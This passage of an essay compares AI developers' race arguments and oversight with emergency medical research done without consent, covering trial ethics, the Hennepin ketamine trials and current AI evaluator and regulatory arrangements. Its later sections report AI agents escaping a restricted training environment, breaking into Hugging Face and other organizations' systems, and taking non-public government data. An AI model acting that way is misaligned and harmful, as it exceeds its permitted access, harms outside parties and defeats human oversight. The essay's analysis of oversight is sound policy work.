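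*Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from strict uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. In the blood substitute trial, researchers began with uncertainty and ended with a count of deaths in each group. No such count supports the figures for AI, even though they look like trial results, so the case of AI is closer to strict uncertainty.

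The estimates are still worth taking seriously, because even the lowest in the table, 0.38 per cent, implies about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. But none of them shows how much the danger would fall if a careful developer won, which is the figure that matters most to the race argument. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, for example, was for AI going badly wrong in general. Nobody has measured the risk from either a careful developer or a less careful one, so a defender of the argument can't calculate the difference.

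People would learn very little about the risk from a successful launch. If a drug kills 5 per cent of patients, researchers will probably see some deaths among the first hundred and can stop the trial. If an AI launch has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, then 19 times out of 20 nobody dies, and the survivors would have seen much the same thing if the chance had been one in a thousand.

Developers can learn from smaller accidents, as they did from the Hugging Face attack, and a defender can reasonably hope that warnings will come before a disaster. That hope depends on the disaster resembling the earlier accidents. In the early trials of the blood substitute, patients mostly did well, which did not prepare the researchers for what happened in the main trial.

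### Whether a crisis lowers the standard of evidence

A defender may object that such demands for evidence are for normal times. Doctors heard the same argument in early 2020, when hundreds of trials of COVID-19 treatments began within weeks, many of them small or badly designed. *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* (London and Kimmelman, 2020) replied that a crisis is no excuse for lowering scientific standards. Kimmelman told Technology Networks that by exceptionalism he meant "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting".

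London and Kimmelman think a study should address an important question, have a rigorous design, and be practical to finish while the answer can still help. Researchers should analyse the results honestly and report them in full. These requirements matter more in a crisis because a wrong answer spreads quickly and weak studies take patients from good ones. McGill University's *Crises are no excuse for lowering standards of clinical research* (2020) quotes the two as conceding that rigour "can't eliminate all uncertainty from medicine", though they thought it could be the most efficient way to find out what works.

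Events soon supported them. In March 2020 the FDA authorized emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on thin evidence. That month British researchers began RECOVERY, a large and rigorous randomized trial. By June, about three months later, they had found that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths among hospitalized patients, while dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among those on ventilators by about a third. The FDA withdrew its authorization of hydroxychloroquine the same month.

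Others thought ordinary science was too slow for a pandemic. *Making Science Better*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observed that a drug typically takes 12 years to reach the market and that peer review can add months or years. It welcomed the faster, more open methods that scientists had adopted. This is a good argument against delays that add nothing to the evidence. RECOVERY's organizers cut many such delays but kept randomization.

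A bolder proposal was to infect healthy volunteers deliberately to test vaccines sooner. Solbakk and colleagues objected that nobody yet knew enough about the virus to inform the volunteers properly, and that there was no reliable treatment if they became seriously ill. Britain went ahead in 2021 with 36 young adults, and none became seriously ill. By then doctors knew more about the disease, and the volunteers had consented, so the trial does little to justify exposing people who haven't consented.

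Solbakk and colleagues also cite a British Medical Association report on what makes abusive research more likely. The factors it lists include beliefs that the scientific need is urgent and overriding and that the research is a national necessity. The race argument relies on both. These beliefs may be true in a particular case, but people who hold them have often accepted weak evidence too readily.

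A defender can fairly answer that RECOVERY compared thousands of patients, but nobody can run a randomized trial of superintelligence, so no developer could meet that standard even in a real emergency. London and Kimmelman's argument counts against skipping tests that a developer could do, but it doesn't require impossible ones. A company with a three-month lead could use that time to test whether its safeguards hold and whether its system can defend anyone against the rival it fears.

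## Who decides, and what protections replace consent

Medical researchers can't declare an emergency on their own authority. They must convince the review board and its independent physician, and they also need the FDA's written authorization before a trial begins, according to the agency's 2006 draft guidance on this part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA can also halt a running trial that no longer meets the conditions. The Department of Veterans Affairs doesn't allow planned emergency research without consent, and the Defense Department requires a waiver from the Secretary of Defense, according to *Research in Emergency Settings*, guidance for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco.

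So a researcher who is sure that patients are dying for lack of his drug must persuade at least two bodies that may not agree with him, while an AI company that says the race leaves it no choice has often persuaded no one outside the company.

Consent lets people learn about a trial, refuse it and leave it, and each of the regulation's other protections partly serves those purposes. In a community consultation, people can object before the board decides, and board members may attend to hear them. Public disclosure beforehand gives objectors a chance to stay out, for example by wearing the bracelet that the PolyHeme trial's organizers offered. Once the trial is running, the data monitoring committee can act on patients' behalf, as one did by stopping the hemoglobin trial in 1998.

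The FDA doesn't expect researchers to keep calling relatives until the treatment window has almost closed, but the review board must approve how long they try. Researchers must inform survivors about the trial, and UCSF also asks those who stay in it to sign a consent form.

### How well consultation works

The FDA has never said how much public support a trial needs. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the agency since 1996. Researchers had submitted surveys for 27 of 41 trials, with answers from 42,448 people, though not everyone answered every question.

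| What people were asked to accept | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| The trial taking place in their community | 86.5% |
| Being enrolled themselves | 73.0% |
| A family member being enrolled | 68.6% |
| Research without consent in principle | 58.4% |

People were more willing to accept a particular trial than the principle behind it, perhaps because they had just heard what the trial might achieve. They were also more willing to have the trial in their community than to be enrolled in it themselves. More than a quarter of those asked about their own enrolment said no or weren't sure.

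The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to become patients. Black Americans made up 29 per cent of those enrolled at American sites, where researchers had recorded race, but only 17 per cent of American survey respondents. Men made up 66 per cent of patients but only 43 per cent of respondents. Groups with more Black or male respondents approved less often, so the totals probably overstate support among likely patients.

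Other forms of consultation can fail simply because few people take part. Relias Media's *Ethics of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Research* quotes Terri Schmidt, an emergency physician in Oregon, who attended a public meeting that drew four people. The meeting was about her hospital's first trial under the exception. The same article describes a review of 28 studies, of which 46 per cent reported community consultation and 36 per cent public disclosure. Some of the others may have done both without reporting it, but a reader of the published results couldn't tell.

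*Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of patient and public views, found no clear official statement of what consultation is for. One suggestion is that it deters researchers from proposing anything they would be embarrassed to explain in public. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* recommends consulting early, while researchers can still change the study or give up the idea of waiving consent. By that standard, an AI company that asks for comments after it has trained a model is consulting rather late.

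### What patients thought afterwards

People who have been through a trial can judge it better than people who have to imagine one, but researchers have seldom asked participants. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) noted in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* that few studies had sought patients' opinions after a trial under the American exception, and none had surveyed people bleeding heavily from injuries.

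More evidence comes from trials with deferred consent, in which researchers ask for consent afterwards. In *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, acceptance ranged from 50 to 95.6 per cent even among the studies that reported favourable views. Three studies found mainly negative views among patients with heart attacks or strokes, and two of these concerned trials the patients had actually been in. One of those trials tested thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a blood clot with an instrument, and its risk may have put people off. In the third study, heart attack patients considering hypothetical trials objected to research on procedures but were more willing to accept research on approved drugs.

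Roger Lewis, an emergency physician in California, told Relias Media that relatively few people enrolled under the exception withdraw or are dissatisfied. He thinks regulators should consider allowing it for more treatments. His observation is encouraging, but it can't include the views of patients who died. Treatment is also usually over by the time a survivor wakes up, so withdrawing may mean little more than refusing follow-up visits.

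### The Hennepin ketamine trials

Between 2014 and 2018, researchers at Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis tested sedatives on more than 1,700 agitated patients without their consent. In two of the four trials, paramedics injected either ketamine (a powerful anaesthetic) or another sedative before the patients reached hospital.

According to *Outrage of Month*, a column by Carome (2021) for the consumer group Public Citizen, the researchers and the hospital's review board judged that the ketamine trials posed no more than minimal risk. The board waived consent on that ground, not under the emergency exception. A minimal-risk waiver doesn't require community consultation, a monitoring committee or a separate application to the FDA.

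But the risk wasn't minimal, because ketamine can interfere with breathing. In the first trial, medical staff put a breathing tube into 25 of the 64 patients who got ketamine (39 per cent) and 3 of the 82 who got haloperidol (4 per cent), according to *Jon B. Cole, MD* (2021), an FDA warning letter to the doctor who led the trials.

Cole applied to the FDA in May 2014 to run much the same trial. The next month, FDA staff told him that he needed a better way to keep out pregnant women and children, because he planned to exclude only those who looked pregnant or under 18. They also warned him that many agitated patients would be drunk or on drugs, which calls for caution with ketamine. He withdrew the application and went ahead without one. The first trial enrolled a pregnant woman, and the second enrolled two children.

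Cole argued that no application was necessary because paramedics already used these drugs as ordinary treatment and remained free to choose among them. The FDA answered that the date determined which drug patients got. They got haloperidol in the first part of the trial and ketamine in the second, when the ambulances no longer carried haloperidol. Paramedics asked for haloperidol back so that they could treat people who weren't eligible for the study. The ambulance service's medical director refused because bringing it back would "dilute the number of potential subjects" in the ketamine group.

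The FDA found that the hospital's board had waived consent for four trials without determining that they met the criteria for a waiver, according to RAPS, a professional society for specialists in medical regulation. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the researchers had first asked the FDA to waive consent for one of the trials, a comparison of four sedatives, and took it to the hospital's board after the agency refused.

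The trials became a scandal in 2018, after a leaked draft report from a city office that investigates police conduct. It described a paramedic who sedated a woman having an asthma attack and told a police officer, "We're doing a study for agitation anyway so I had to give her ketamine." The hospital promised that June to stop the research, but Star Tribune's *FDA says HCMC doctors kept ketamine study going after pledging to stop* reports that the FDA found it had continued. In 2021 the FDA sent warning letters and accepted the doctors' plans to improve. It later declined to take further action, according to The Hospitalist. Carome had wanted the FDA to temporarily bar the doctors from drug trials and make the hospital tell every patient what had happened.

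The emergency exception might not have covered these trials either, since severe agitation isn't always life-threatening. But claiming the exception would have sent the decision to the FDA, which already knew about the main dangers. The minimal-risk waiver left the decision with the hospital's own board.

AI developers can choose among labels too. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, even though that label suggests nobody outside the company is exposed. When the label determines which safeguards apply, someone outside the company needs to check it.

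### Who checks AI developers

An AI company's closest equivalent to a hospital review board is a safety committee of its directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to hold back a model, a power OpenAI confirmed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Like Hennepin's board, the committee is part of the organization whose work it reviews.

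Outside evaluators have gained more access since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, though it may ask METR to omit information such as customer data and details of how a model is built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the omission was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank regulator, however, METR can't order the company to change its conduct.

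OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the means of controlling them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access.

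Those limits are considerable. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. A critic it quotes says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise.

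Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed that. The article adds that nobody has settled who should pay the evaluators.

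The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but commits them to less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the policy as a light regulatory approach and quotes the President's term for it, "self-policing".

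After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. It said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

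Governments have stronger tools. Illinois has a law on outside audits, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to investigate general-purpose models, fine their developers, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. California is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

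| Arrangement | Closest medical counterpart | Is it binding? | Who is independent? | Who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Hospital review board | Through company rules and commitments to two states | Its members are directors, not outsiders | The committee can hold back a release |
| METR at Anthropic | Monitoring committee | By agreement with the company | METR | Only Anthropic, though METR can publish |
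| Four assessors at OpenAI | Monitoring committee, with narrower access | By agreement with the company | The assessors | Only OpenAI |
| White House accord | Review board and monitoring committee | No | Auditors the companies hire | Only the companies |
| Illinois's audit law | Outside inspection | Yes, as state law | The auditor | An audit alone stops nothing |
| California's auditor registry | A list of qualified reviewers | A registry sets no limits on AI models | Depends on the auditor | Nobody |
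| EU AI Act | The FDA | Yes | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU market |
| California's lawsuit | A court order | Only if the state wins | The judge | The judge |

The Commission is the closest equivalent to the FDA, but a developer doesn't need its permission to train a model, whereas a trial sponsor needs the FDA's permission before enrolling the first patient. The Commission's power over sales applies to models offered in Europe. A lawsuit normally comes after something has gone wrong. None of these arrangements requires a developer that cites a race to prove to an outsider, before starting work, that the emergency is real.

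Medical oversight is also less independent than it looks. Hospitals appoint their own review boards, and sponsors pay for monitoring committees. But a medical sponsor can't lawfully proceed if the outside regulator refuses permission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could in most cases carry on after a damning report from their evaluators. Doing so would damage their reputations and might lead to legal penalties.

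How quickly someone can act also matters. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's account of the 20 September incident, in which an agent escaped its restricted environment during training. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested that claim.

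### Whether the people affected were told

An emergency trial's staff must tell the patient or his family about the enrollment at the earliest feasible opportunity. The incidents of 2026 are roughly comparable, because AI agents being tested reached organizations that hadn't agreed to take part.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI did. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face's investigators traced the agents' actions to between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible on 21 July, eight days after the last of those actions. OpenAI says it had worked this out only the day before. If so, it disclosed this promptly, and its failure was not noticing what its own experiment was doing. California alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over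 Hugging Face hack*.

The Australian case is harder to judge. According to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In October an OpenAI spokesman said the company had notified affected organizations. That statement is too general to show whether Australian officials heard within days or months. Even when a government department is told, the people whose records it holds may not hear about it, whereas medical researchers must try to reach each patient or a relative.

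Companies other than OpenAI have had such incidents too. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the first three of its cases on 30 July and that the tests involved went back to April.

Nobody outside the companies knows how complete these disclosures are. California says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were attacks, and many may have harmed nobody. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of the full set. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its response had been extensive and transparent, and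 that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not qualify. Even when an incident is reported, the report goes to the state, so the organization whose computers an agent entered might not be told.

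### Whether good protections could make up for a failed condition

A developer could provide every protection on the list by consulting the public, publishing its plans, accepting outside monitors who can halt its work, and promising to inform anyone its systems affect. One might think that this much care makes the exposure acceptable, even if most of the people endangered could have been asked and there were reasonable alternatives.

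Protections limit the harm of enrolling people without consent, but they don't give researchers a reason to do so. The American regulation requires them in addition to its other conditions, and a board may not accept them in place of those conditions. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* explains that consultation is not a substitute for consent and can't make an unethical study ethical. PolyHeme's researchers surveyed nearly 3,000 people, but that didn't help a patient who went without blood in a hospital that had plenty.

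The other answer is that this is the wrong standard for a project that affects a whole society. People judge a nuclear power station by whether an independent regulator approved it, whether the public had a real chance to object, and whether someone can shut it down, rather than by whether its neighbours are incapable of consenting. If Hansson and Häggström are right that individual consent doesn't suit such projects, strong protections could be a large part of what makes the exposure legitimate.

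This second answer is persuasive for risks that a society can survive and learn from, such as a model that might break into a few companies' computers. It is much weaker for a risk of extinction, where an outsider needs the power to refuse permission beforehand. A developer that obtained such permission wouldn't need to claim an emergency, but most of the arrangements in the table give no outsider that power.
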